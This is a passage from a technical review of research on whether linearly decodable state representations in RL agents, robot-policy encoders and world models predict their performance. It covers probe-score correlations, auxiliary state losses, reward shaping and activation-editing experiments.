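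The policies controlled simulated robot arms in MetaWorld (50 tabletop tasks), RoboCasa (24 kitchen tasks) and SimplerEnv (10 tasks that imitate real set-ups, for two robots called Google and WidowX). For each object, the state included its position, orientation, bounding box and material. For the scene as a whole, it included the lighting, the angles of the robot's joints and the position of its gripper. The probe score combines all of these:

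1. Average the frozen activations over the part of the image that contains an object, or over the whole image for the scene variables.
2. Fit a linear layer that predicts the variables from these averages.
3. Score each variable by accuracy if it is a category, and by negative squared error if it is a number.
4. Rescale each variable's scores so that the worst of the nine encoders gets 0 and the best gets 1, then take the mean over all variables.

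The last step makes the score relative. If all nine encoders identified the lighting with 97.0% to 97.4% accuracy, their rescaled scores would still run from 0 to 1, and this trivial difference in accuracy would count as much as a large one for object position.

Dong and colleagues trained each policy to imitate 50 demonstrations per task and measured its success over 100 attempts per task. The table shows the Pearson correlation between that success and each of four measures, the state probe and three alternatives. The short trial trains a policy on five demonstrations and tests it in five episodes per task. Segmentation measures how well a small decoder can outline objects, and ImageNet measures how well the encoder's activations separate photographs by category.

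| Simulator | State probe | Short trial | Segmentation | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaWorld | 0.69 | 0.65 | −0.27 | 0.59 |
| RoboCasa | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| SimplerEnv, Google robot | 0.87 | 0.62 | −0.48 | −0.66 |
| SimplerEnv, WidowX robot | 0.69 | −0.13 | 0.05 | −0.25 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.35 | −0.04 | −0.02 |

The state probe did best in every row. A longer version of the trial, with the full number of test episodes, beat it on MetaWorld with a correlation of 0.89, but its correlations elsewhere were only −0.04 to 0.35. The longer version also took about ten hours instead of four minutes.

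However, these correlations are uncertain because they come from only nine encoders. The 95% confidence interval is 0.05 to 0.93 for the correlation of 0.69, and 0.49 to 0.97 for the correlation of 0.87. More test episodes would not narrow these intervals much, because the success rates are already precise. On MetaWorld, MAE and the ResNet both succeeded about 63% of the time, although their probe scores were 0.63 and 0.72. CLIP's probe score was 0.62, close to MAE's, but it succeeded only 56% of the time.

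These results count against the version of the confound in which some encoders are simply better than others, because the ranking changed between simulators. Encoders trained on ImageNet photographs did well in MetaWorld's cartoon-like scenes, while R3M did well in the realistic SimplerEnv. ImageNet accuracy, a common measure of general quality, correlates positively with success in one simulator and negatively in the other. Size does not explain the ranking either, since on MetaWorld the ResNet, with 12 million parameters, did far better than Stable Diffusion, with about 860 million.

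The correlation could still come from how well an encoder's pretraining suits a particular simulator's images. An encoder that handles those images badly may make every variable harder to read, whether or not the policy needs it. One way to test this is to check which variables' probe accuracy predicts policy performance, since the graded regulator claim concerns only the relevant ones. When Dong and colleagues kept only the target objects and the gripper, the correlation fell from 0.69 to 0.62 on MetaWorld and rose from 0.76 to 0.77 on RoboCasa. Leaving out object positions, which the arm needs for almost every task, raised it to 0.73 on MetaWorld. With nine encoders, changes this small could be chance, but they give no sign that the relevant variables matter most. The full score may predict well because averaging over many variables gives a steadier measure of how well an encoder handles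 the images.

The average can also be misleading. On the WidowX tasks, it overestimated how well MAE would do, because MAE was the best encoder for pose and shape but ranked poorly on the variables more closely related to success there.

Dong and colleagues also used five of the encoders to train policies for two tasks on a real robot arm. Probe scores from the simulator correlated at 0.71 with real success, which is not significant with only five points. When they let policy training adjust the encoders on MetaWorld, all the encoders improved, but DINOv2 gained a lot and MoCo v3 very little, so the ranking changed. A probe of the frozen network may therefore predict poorly how well a policy will do once training can change the network.

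These experiments test perception more than memory, since most of the state is visible in the image. The policies learned by imitation, so the results don't show how much an encoder would help an agent that had to find reward by itself.

### Cube solvers with more or less practice at tracking the cube

Gupta, Leslie and colleagues (2025), in *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, varied the representation deliberately instead of comparing ready-made networks. They trained transformers to solve Rubik's Cubes, both the small 2×2×2 version and the standard 3×3×3. The input lists the colours of a scrambled cube and then the moves made so far. It never shows the cube after a move, so the network has to work out the current state. Training had three stages:

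1. In *state pretraining*, the network reads random moves and predicts the colour of every square after each one.
2. In *fine-tuning*, it imitates the shortest solutions.
3. In reinforcement learning, it makes eight attempts at each scramble and receives a reward of 1 for each attempt that solves the cube. The algorithm, GRPO, makes the moves in successful attempts more likely.

For each cube, Gupta and colleagues trained 41 models that differed only in the first stage. One had no state pretraining, and the others used between one eighth and all of the pretraining data, for one to five passes. Later stages could still change the representation, but the models already differed before any of them received a reward.

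Linear probes then predicted the colour of each square. On the small cube, average probe accuracy was 0.39 without state pretraining and 0.75 after five pretraining passes over one eighth of the data. The next table sorts the models into six groups by probe accuracy and shows how many percentage points reinforcement learning added to the share of cubes solved.

| Group, by probe accuracy | Gain, 2×2×2 | Gain, 3×3×3 |
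|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.6 | 5.6 |
| Second | 9.4 | 4.7 |
| Third | 17.5 | 4.9 |
| Fourth | 20.6 | 5.2 |
| Fifth | 22.3 | 5.7 |
| Highest | 23.9 | 6.0 |

Across all 41 models, the Pearson correlation between probe accuracy and gain is 0.80 for the small cube and 0.35 for the standard one. Without the lowest group, the correlations rise to 0.94 and 0.84. Gupta and colleagues argue that fitting one straight line to all the models is misleading because the lowest group behaves differently, for opposite reasons on the two cubes. On the small cube, those models solved only 0% to 2% of scrambles after fine-tuning, so reinforcement learning had almost no successes to build on. On the standard cube, they already solved 12% to 24%, mostly easy ones, and had the most room for improvement.

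Both explanations are plausible, but the conclusion depends on the exclusion only on the standard cube. On the small cube, gains rise with probe accuracy, though not linearly, even with all 41 models included (Spearman correlation 0.96). On the standard cube, the model with no state pretraining gained 6.4 points, from 12.1% to 18.5%, while the one with the most gained 6.1, from 38.3% to 44.4%. As shares of the cubes each had left to solve, these gains are 7% and 10%, which supports the explanation about room for improvement.

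The correlation of 0.84 also corresponds to a small effect. From the second group to the highest, the average gain on the standard cube rises by only 1.3 points. Probe accuracy on that cube correlates much more closely with the final share of cubes solved, at 0.98, but that figure was already 0.96 before reinforcement learning. Since reinforcement learning added between 4 and 6.5 points to every model, probe accuracy was mostly predicting a difference that fine-tuning had already produced.

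The amount of pretraining affects both probe accuracy and policy performance. Pretraining trains the network on exactly what the probe measures, but also gives it more practice with cubes and moves in general. A control group pretrained for just as long on a different prediction about the same sequences would help separate these effects.

Another experiment in the paper comes closer to that control. It fine-tuned two groups of models on the same solutions, one to predict both the state and the next move, and the other to predict only the move. On the standard cube, the models that also predicted the state solved 25.7% of scrambles before reinforcement learning and 29.6% after it, compared with 14.7% and 16.9% for the others. The amount of data can't explain this difference, though the number of training steps may have differed.

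Gupta and colleagues also tested whether the networks use the state that the probes decode. They used the probes' weights to replace the current cube in the activations with another that was equally far from solved but shared no good next move with it. The intervention succeeded if the network's preferred move was then a good one for the inserted cube. It succeeded more often in the models that had learned to predict the state, so those models rely more on the state in the form that the probes read. This comparison covers three training recipes, not the 41 models behind the correlations.

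State pretraining teaches a model to track the cube, but when the total amount of data is fixed, it leaves less for fine-tuning, where the model learns to choose moves. Under that limit, the models with the longest training solved the most cubes when only an eighth of the data went to pretraining. With a larger share, the lost training on moves outweighed the benefit of a better representation.

### An almost perfect map and a lost agent

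A system can fail to reach its goal even when position can be decoded from it almost without error. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) introduced a system that learns from recorded images and actions without any reward. An encoder turns each image into 192 numbers, and a predictor estimates the next 192 from the current ones and an action. To reach a goal, a planner uses the predictor to simulate 300 random action sequences, keeps the 30 that end closest to the encoded goal image, samples new sequences around those, and repeats.

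In TwoRoom, the simplest task used to test LeWorldModel, a dot has to pass through a door in the wall between two rooms. Linear probes predict the dot's position with a correlation of 0.996 for both LeWorldModel and PLDM, a similar system, and 0.824 for DINO-WM, which plans with frozen DINOv2 activations. Yet LeWorldModel reached only about 87% of goals, while PLDM and DINO-WM reached between 97% and 100%, despite DINO-WM's lower probe score. Maes and colleagues suggest that LeWorldModel's lower success rate is due to the predictor or the planning procedure, not the representation.

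The probe barely distinguishes the three encoders here, because a small neural network can recover the position from each with a correlation of at least 0.999. All three contain the position and differ only in how they encode it. On Push-T, where the agent pushes a block into place, the encoders differ more and the probe is more useful. The block's angle was hardest to decode from PLDM, with a linear correlation of 0.75, compared with 0.90 for LeWorldModel and 0.98 for DINO-WM. PLDM also had the lowest success rate, at 78%, compared with 96% for LeWorldModel and 92% for DINO-WM.

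In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, Singh (2026) rebuilt LeWorldModel and tested it on TwoRoom, with the goal set to the agent's recorded position either 25 or 100 frames later. The table includes the weights that Maes and colleagues released and two of Singh's own models. One-step error is the predictor's error relative to the error from assuming that nothing moves.

| Model | One-step error | 25 frames, 50 steps allowed | 100 frames, 50 steps | 100 frames, 150 steps |
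|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's earlier model | 0.83 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| Released model | 0.41 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| Singh's corrected model | 0.12 | 94% | 20% | 26% |
| Random actions | – | 18% | 0% | 2% |

The corrected model's linear probe explains 99.7% of the variance in position. If positions were spread evenly over the arena, about 192 units across, the typical error would be about 3 units. The agent only has to come within 16 units of its goal, so the representation is precise enough for the task. Yet with the same encoder, success ranges from 94% to 20% depending on the distance to the goal.

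A probe can't detect this change because it tests one image at a time. The planner also needs predictions that stay accurate over many steps, and distances between activations that reflect how hard a place is to reach. It plans only 25 frames ahead, so when the goal is farther away, it has to use those distances to score plans that stop short of the goal. With 50 steps allowed, planning with either of the more accurate predictors ended farther from distant goals, on average, than taking random actions, because it overshot.

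The reversed ranking at 100 frames is less certain than the failure itself. Singh used one seed per model, and the two models that overshot also received three past frames as input, while the earlier model received one. Goals 100 frames away came only from episodes in which the data-collecting policy ran out of time, so they may be unusually difficult.

The planner's search method can matter just as much. On Push-T, Maes and colleagues kept the trained LeWorldModel and changed only the algorithm that searches for action sequences. Success ranged from 26% with simple gradient descent to 96% with the sampling method described above.

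Singh also describes a failure caused by the images. For three training runs, the planning tests used a simplified drawing of TwoRoom that looked almost the same as the original to a person. In the encoder's representation, however, the simplified images were 25 times farther from the training images than the training images were from one another. Planning did worse than random actions, while a probe tested on the original images still explained 99% of the variance. To predict how a policy will do, a probe has to be tested on the images the policy will receive.

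### How accurate does a representation have to be?

A decoding error that makes no difference in TwoRoom can be too large for another task. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) studied this in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* using CartPole, where a cart has to swing a pole upright and balance it. They report decoding error as a percentage of the error of a probe trained on shuffled answers.

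In one experiment, LeWorldModel received the true state after up to three layers of reversible scrambling, which made the input harder to interpret without removing any information. With one layer, the error in decoded positions was about 0.5% and the system solved the task. With two layers, the error was above 1.5% and the system failed. A version trained on images had an error slightly above 1% and also failed. The system therefore succeeded at one of these errors and failed at the other two, although all three would look excellent in most probing studies. These results don't establish a threshold for position error alone, because scrambling also made velocity harder to decode and the predictor less accurate.

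Velocity is a natural suspect, since a single image doesn't show it. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained versions of LeWorldModel on one or three past frames, with and without the true velocities as an additional input:

| Input | Velocity error | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| One frame | 130% | 171 |
| Three frames | 10% | 151 |
| Three frames and true velocities | 1.3% | 178 |
| One frame and true velocities | 1.3% | 195 |
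| True state, no images | 0.7% | 757 |

Reducing the velocity error a hundredfold barely changed the reward, which rose only when the system received the whole state directly. Better velocities improved the system's predictions over 30 steps, but Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider point out that a swing-up takes longer than that. TD-MPC2, which learns from reward, also gained little reward when given the true velocities, although they cut its velocity error from 11% to 2%.

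They also separated decoding from prediction completely by letting a planner use the CartPole simulator itself as its model. When they used the true state as the representation and added random noise to each predicted step, probes still decoded the state perfectly but reward fell as the noise increased, which is a planning gap by construction. When they instead kept the predictions exact and added noise to the encoder, decoding remained good, and reward could stay high even after small encoding errors had grown large enough to ruin long predictions. This is because the planner observes the cart again after acting, and each new observation replaces the old prediction before its errors have grown.

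## Does changing what an agent represents change how well it acts?

Freezing a network before training a policy on it shows that the representation came first, but frozen networks still differ in many ways besides the state they encode. A more direct test is to change what an agent represents and see whether its behaviour changes. Researchers have done this during training, by giving the agent an extra training signal, and after training, by editing its memory vector while it acts.

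### Teaching an agent the state

Allchin trained some of his agents with an *auxiliary loss*, a second objective alongside the reward. At every step, the network had to predict the automaton's true state as well as choose symbols, and its prediction errors adjusted the layers used for both tasks. The agent never received the state as an input. The table compares agents trained on reward alone with agents trained on both objectives. The figures for the second group are approximate because they come from differences and ratios that Allchin reports.

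| States in the counter | Return, reward only | Return, with state loss | Probe gap, reward only | Probe gap, with state loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| 7 | 0.65 | 1.01 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 11 | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.19 | 0.61 |

On the two smallest counters, agents trained on reward alone had already learned most of what the state loss could add, and return barely changed when it was included. On the larger counters, adding the loss raised both probe accuracy and return a lot. The task, observations, reward and optimiser were the same with and without the loss, so the agents trained on reward alone probably got low returns on the larger counters because they hadn't learned the state.

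The state loss helped less on tasks where agents already encoded the state. On ends_with_1000, where agents trained on reward alone had a planning gap, it added less than 0.20 to return, the minimum gain for Allchin to count a task as hard. This is expected, because teaching agents a state they already encode shouldn't close a planning gap.

The state loss also gives the network something to learn from at every step, whereas the reward arrives once per episode. That alone might improve the network's memory, whatever it had to predict. Two other losses that Allchin tried count against this explanation. Predicting the symbol emitted at the current step did not raise return on parity or mod 3, and sometimes lowered it. Predicting random noise on the five-state counter left return at 0.50. But neither loss required the network to remember much. A stronger control would make the network track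 something equally demanding that never affects the reward, such as a second counter.

*Reward shaping* improves the representation without asking the network to predict anything. The agent receives an additional reward at each step, equal to

F = dΦ(q′) − Φ(q),

where q and q′ are the states before and after the step, d is the discount, and Φ is the best achievable chance of winning from a state. A move into a better state therefore pays immediately. Over an episode the additional rewards cancel, except for terms at the start and end, so with suitable end terms the best policy stays the same. With shaping, PPO agents reached a probe gap of 0.30 on parity and 0.35 on mod 3, close to the 0.28 and 0.36 that the state loss produced.

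Shaping shows that a better learning signal can produce a better representation, but it can't isolate the representation's effect on return, because the additional reward also helps the agent learn directly which actions are good. Shaping's effect on parity is also hard to explain. Both states in parity are equally valuable until the last symbol, so if Φ accounts for the steps remaining, shaping gives the agent no information about its earlier choices.

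### Changing the observations or the task

Allchin also made the state easier to learn by showing the agent an extra symbol at each step. With probability β, this symbol identified the current state, and otherwise it was random. In some runs, the network was also trained to predict the symbol before seeing it, using a loss that doesn't require labels for the true state.

At β = 0.1 the hint is very weak. On the five-state counter, it matches the true state 28% of the time, compared with 20% for pure noise, and carries about 0.03 bits per step when the states are equally common. The ordinary symbols already determine the state, so the best achievable return is the same with and without the hint.

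These are Allchin's results on the five-state counter, including the runs with a hold action, with standard deviations over seeds:

| Condition | Seeds | Return | Probe gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original task | 3 | 0.50 ± 0.22 | 0.17 ± 0.16 |
| Hold action added | 3 | 0.89 ± 0.09 | 0.27 ± 0.04 |
| Additional symbol always random, prediction loss | 3 | 0.50 ± 0.24 | 0.14 ± 0.16 |
| β = 0.1, no prediction loss | 5 | 0.90 ± 0.07 | 0.38 ± 0.02 |
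| β = 0.1, prediction loss | 5 | 0.93 ± 0.04 | 0.47 ± 0.02 |

Informative observations alone raised return from 0.50 to 0.90 and the probe gap from 0.14 to 0.38. The true effect may be smaller, since the five-seed run of the original task had a return of 0.72 and a probe gap of 0.24. Informative observations also change the agent's input by giving the network some information about the state, which can guide its choice of action as well as its memory.

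The hold action changes the task, because an agent that can stay in the accepting state needs to count less. The high return may therefore not be due to better knowledge of the state. Holding also makes the accepting state more common, which lowers the largest possible probe gap, so the gap of 0.27 is hard to compare with the others.

The last two rows give the cleanest comparison, because their agents had the same task, observations, seeds and training budget and differed only in the prediction loss. The loss raised the probe gap by 0.09, about six times the standard error of the difference. Return rose by 0.03, less than its standard error of about 0.04, so the improvement in the representation made no clear difference to return.

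That isn't strong evidence against the graded regulator claim, because a return of 0.90 left little room for improvement. On sequences of 65 to 128 symbols, at least twice as long as any in training, the prediction loss raised return from 0.61 to 0.80, although the size of this gain is uncertain with only five seeds. The more accurate representation may have mattered only when the agent had to keep count for longer.

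### A foraging agent that tracks its position

An auxiliary loss also improved both performance and decoding in a much richer environment. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, built ForageWorld, a 96×96 grid where the agent sees only the 9×11 cells around it. The agent has to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators. Food comes in patches that run out and slowly refill, so a good agent remembers where they are and returns to them. At each step, the agent receives a reward of 0.5, minus 0.2 for each of health, food, water and energy that is below half. The layout changes in every episode.

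The agents had a GRU with 512 units and trained with PPO for three billion steps, with five seeds per condition. Most also had to predict their position relative to where they started. Their observations didn't include this position, so they had to work it out from their movements. The training objective included the squared error of this prediction, weighted by 0.025.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues then fitted linear decoders to the memory vector, training them on the first 75% of each episode and testing them on the rest. In agents trained with the position loss, the decoders could recover the agent's past and future positions up to 50 to 100 steps away. In agents trained without it, decoding fell to chance, and the agents performed worse in large arenas but not in small ones.

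The difference between arenas supports the explanation that position matters. An agent in a small arena can come across food without knowing where it is, but in a large one it can wander for a long time. If the loss had only improved training in general, it should have helped somewhat in small arenas too, unless agents there were already doing about as well as they could.

The improvement in decoding is much less surprising, because the loss trained the agents to represent exactly what was then decoded. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also chose the weight of 0.025 from several values to balance performance against the quality of the position encoding, which made the chosen agents more likely to do well on both.

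In other ForageWorld results, position decodability and performance did not always change together. Agents trained without the position loss moved around in much the same way as the others, even though a decoder could not find their position. Replacing the GRU with a network without memory did far more damage than removing the loss, so the agents without the loss must have remembered something useful, perhaps how to get from one patch to another instead of where they were on a map. Removing 90% of the network's weights during training made position easier to decode without changing performance.

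### Editing the memory vector

Training changes affect many things at once, so researchers also edit the activations of finished agents. Allchin's version of the test uses the probe to find out whether an agent acts on the state that the probe decodes:

1. From the weights of a linear probe, find the direction in which the memory vector has to move for the probe to report a different state.
2. While the agent is acting, shift its memory vector along that direction.
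3. Check whether the agent's preferred symbol changes to the one that the new state calls for.
4. Repeat the test with a shift of the same size in a random direction.

When the agent chooses the last symbol in the mod 3 task, the right choice depends on the number's remainder after division by 3. Appending a binary digit doubles the number and adds the digit. If the remainder is 0, the agent should choose 0, which keeps the number divisible by 3. If the remainder is 1, it should choose 1, because 2 × 1 + 1 = 3. Shifting the agent's memory from "remainder 0" to "remainder 1" should therefore change its choice from 0 to 1.

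The random direction is necessary because any large enough shift can change what a network does. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, edited a network that predicts the next frame of the Atari game Breakout. Larger shifts along the probe's direction for the ball's position changed the predictions more, with a correlation of 0.97, but shifts in a random direction might well do the same. Zhang also measured only how much the predictions changed, not whether the predicted ball moved to the right place, whereas Allchin's test checks for a particular change of action.

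In seven policies trained with an auxiliary loss, the edit produced the expected action in 32% to 68% of cases, compared with 0% to 21% for edits in random directions. So these policies made some use of the state in the form the probe reads. The auxiliary loss may have helped by making the state easy to read in the layers the agent uses to choose actions.

The results were mixed for agents that had learned from reward alone and had a planning gap. On ends_with_101, where the agent has to finish the sequence with 101, editing the represented state led to the expected action in 4% to 47% of cases across five seeds, compared with 4% to 7% for edits in random directions. Three of the seeds did better than random and two did not. Agents trained the same way on the same task can therefore differ in whether they act on a state that a probe can decode. A planning gap could mean that the agent ignores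 the state, or that it uses the state but chooses badly.

Even a successful edit can be ambiguous. When one symbol is left in the parity task, the correct action is always 0 if the count is even and 1 if it is odd. The direction that separates even from odd may therefore also push the agent towards choosing 1, so an edit along it could change the action without changing anything the agent uses as a count.

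A task in which the same state calls for different actions depending on the goal would avoid this problem. In ForkWorld, the small grid with a hidden swap of the up and down controls, changing "normal" to "swapped" in the agent's memory should make an agent with the upper goal switch from up to down and an agent with the lower goal switch from down to up. An edit that only pushed the agent towards one button couldn't produce both changes.

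### Why an edit can fail

An edit can fail to change an agent's behavior even when the agent uses the state being edited. Suppose a T-Maze agent stores the sign in two units, a and b, which are both 1 after "up" and both −1 after "down". A probe that reads only a is perfectly accurate, but if the agent turns according to b, changing a doesn't affect the turn. Copying the whole memory vector from the same step of a "down" episode into an "up" episode would change both units, and the agent would turn down.

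Brodjian and colleagues found cases of this in their networks that predict Othello moves or the view of two moving discs. They edited the activations in two ways. The first shifted them just far enough for a linear probe to decode the new state. The second replaced one layer's activations with the output of an *inverse map*, a separate network trained to produce a full set of activations from a description of the state. They then compared the network's next prediction with what the real environment would produce from the edited state.

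The edit index measures only the parts of the prediction that should change. It is −1 if they still match the original state and +1 if they match the edited one. To count as a success, an edit also had to leave the rest of the prediction reasonably accurate.

| Environment | Linear probe score | Edit index, probe direction | Edit index, inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, standard rules | 0.98 | +0.82 | +0.81 |
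| Othello, simpler placement, pieces flip | 0.95 | +0.35 | +0.66 |
| Othello, simpler placement, no flips | 0.99 | −0.23 | −0.03 |
| Othello, standard placement, no flips | 1.00 | −0.95 | −0.93 |
| Moving discs | 0.87 | −0.10 | +0.59 |

Probe scores are high throughout, but they don't predict which edits work. The Othello variant with a perfect probe score has the worst edit index. Without flips and with standard placement, every game fills the same checkerboard pattern, so a piece's colour follows from its cell. A probe can therefore decode the colour even if the network doesn't represent it separately from the cell, so the colour is plausibly decodable but unused.

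For the moving discs, the probe's output matched the new position exactly after the probe-direction edit, yet the predicted image hardly moved. The inverse map succeeded, so activations that would produce the right image did exist, but the probe's direction didn't lead to them. The third row calls for similar caution, because the inverse map failed when Brodjian and colleagues fitted it to all steps of the game but reached +0.86 when they fitted it to a single step.

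Overwriting a whole layer with the inverse map shows that the layer controls the prediction, but not which variable in the layer matters. Brodjian and colleagues concluded that the disc network probably shifts its recent frames and gradually refines a picture of the next one. The inverse map works by writing a rough version of that picture into the network, so its success doesn't show that the network represents position as such.

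Changing the network's training could make the decoded state more useful to it. The new training showed the discs from a different viewpoint in each frame, rather than a fixed one, and gave the network that viewpoint only after its activations had been computed, so the activations had to serve every possible view. In a version with coarse images, the edit index along the probe's direction rose from +0.21 to +0.55. The gain disappeared when the network had access to the whole history after receiving the viewpoint. Wentworth's repair of the good regulator theorem relies on a similar requirement to serve many possible later decisions.

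The layer at which researchers edit also matters. In the standard Othello network, edits along the probe's direction worked best around the middle layers and failed in the later ones, where the network had already begun turning the board into legal moves. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image networks that count objects and found that probes could read the count from some final-layer activations that no longer affected the answer. It also found that replacing some middle-layer activations changed the answer, even though probes could recover little about the count from them.

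Experiments that remove information give similar results. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) studied networks that solve Sudoku puzzles and mazes. Deleting a probe's direction from the activations changed behaviour about as little as deleting random directions, while interventions on the full activations had much larger effects. The networks needed those activations, but the probes' directions did not capture the parts that mattered most.

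Replacing the whole memory vector can also show how much memory helps an agent over a whole episode, beyond its effect on a single action. The recurrent navigation agents in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) typically took about 250 steps to settle into a solution. Starting them with the memory vector of an agent that had already settled cut this to about 50. When the experimenters randomised the dimensions selected by a correlation analysis and kept the rest, the time rose back to about 250. The faster settling therefore depended on something in those dimensions, but this test alone doesn't show that it was the environment state.

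The most effective place to intervene may even be outside the activations. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), language models moving around a grid world often had the relevant information available when they acted badly. After they reasoned in writing, their actions fit their beliefs better, even though a probe decoded the state less precisely. Editing the written reasoning strongly changed which actions they preferred. Editing an internal representation had much less effect, but that representation predicted how decisive the models would be, so the result is only weak evidence about whether they used their representation of the state.

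### Measuring use alongside return

To test whether better agents rely more on the state, researchers would have to repeat these edits across checkpoints, network sizes or seeds and compare the results with return. No one seems to have done this for agents trained by reward, except in very small comparisons. Bush and colleagues edited only the fully trained Sokoban agent, and the cube study compared edits across only three training recipes.

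The broadest experiment of this kind, Xun's *Lagged Coupling* (2026), tested six sizes of the Pythia language models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints each. At every size, a linear probe could identify the target variable almost perfectly from the earliest checkpoint, after 1,000 training steps. Shifting the activations along the probe's direction had no detectable effect on the model's answer in 43 of the 48 combinations of size and checkpoint. In four others, all early in training, the shift moved the answer the wrong way, and in only one did it move the answer the right way.

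Xun concluded that internal information becomes readable before it affects behaviour. But the edits worked in only one of 48 tests, so they don't show when the models began to use the information. The one success could be due to chance, which would produce about two at this threshold.

The models' own answers also improved during training. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the AUC of its answer scores against the correct answers rose from 0.53 to 0.97. Information about the answer must therefore have reached the output, even though edits along the probe's direction did not affect the output. The edits' lack of effect looks more like the failure in the moving-disc networks than evidence that the models did not use the information.

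Edit size also complicates comparisons between checkpoints. In Xun's models, activations along the probe's direction grew by a factor of up to 57 during training, so a shift of fixed size became relatively smaller. Xun tried several sizes, and none had an effect in the unresponsive cases. A comparison across training should still scale each edit to the usual distance between the activations for the two states. Otherwise, an edit may appear to weaken only because the activations have grown.

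In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) avoided some of these problems by replacing one belief with another. They trained transformers to predict the output of two automata that respond to each other. A linear probe recovered the belief about each automaton more accurately as training progressed, eventually explaining at least 99.2% of the variance. They then replaced the part of the activations that encoded the belief about one automaton with the corresponding part from another sequence.

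Replacing the network's belief moved its predictions about 98% of the way to what Bayes' rule would give for the new belief, averaged over five seeds. Partial replacements produced intermediate predictions, so the network responded to degrees of belief. The same method failed on some other pairs of automata. These networks learned to predict rather than to earn reward. All five seeds also reached high accuracy, so there is little difference in performance to compare with how strongly each network used its beliefs.

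For agents trained by reward, Allchin's five seeds on ends_with_101 come closest to providing the missing comparison. Their response to the edit ranged from 4% to 47%, a large difference for agents that share a task and a training recipe. If the seeds that responded more strongly also had higher returns, that would suggest that using the state matters for return even when every agent encodes it. Five seeds are too few to settle this, and a fair test would also need edits that don't depend on the probe's direction, such as swapping memory vectors between episodes.
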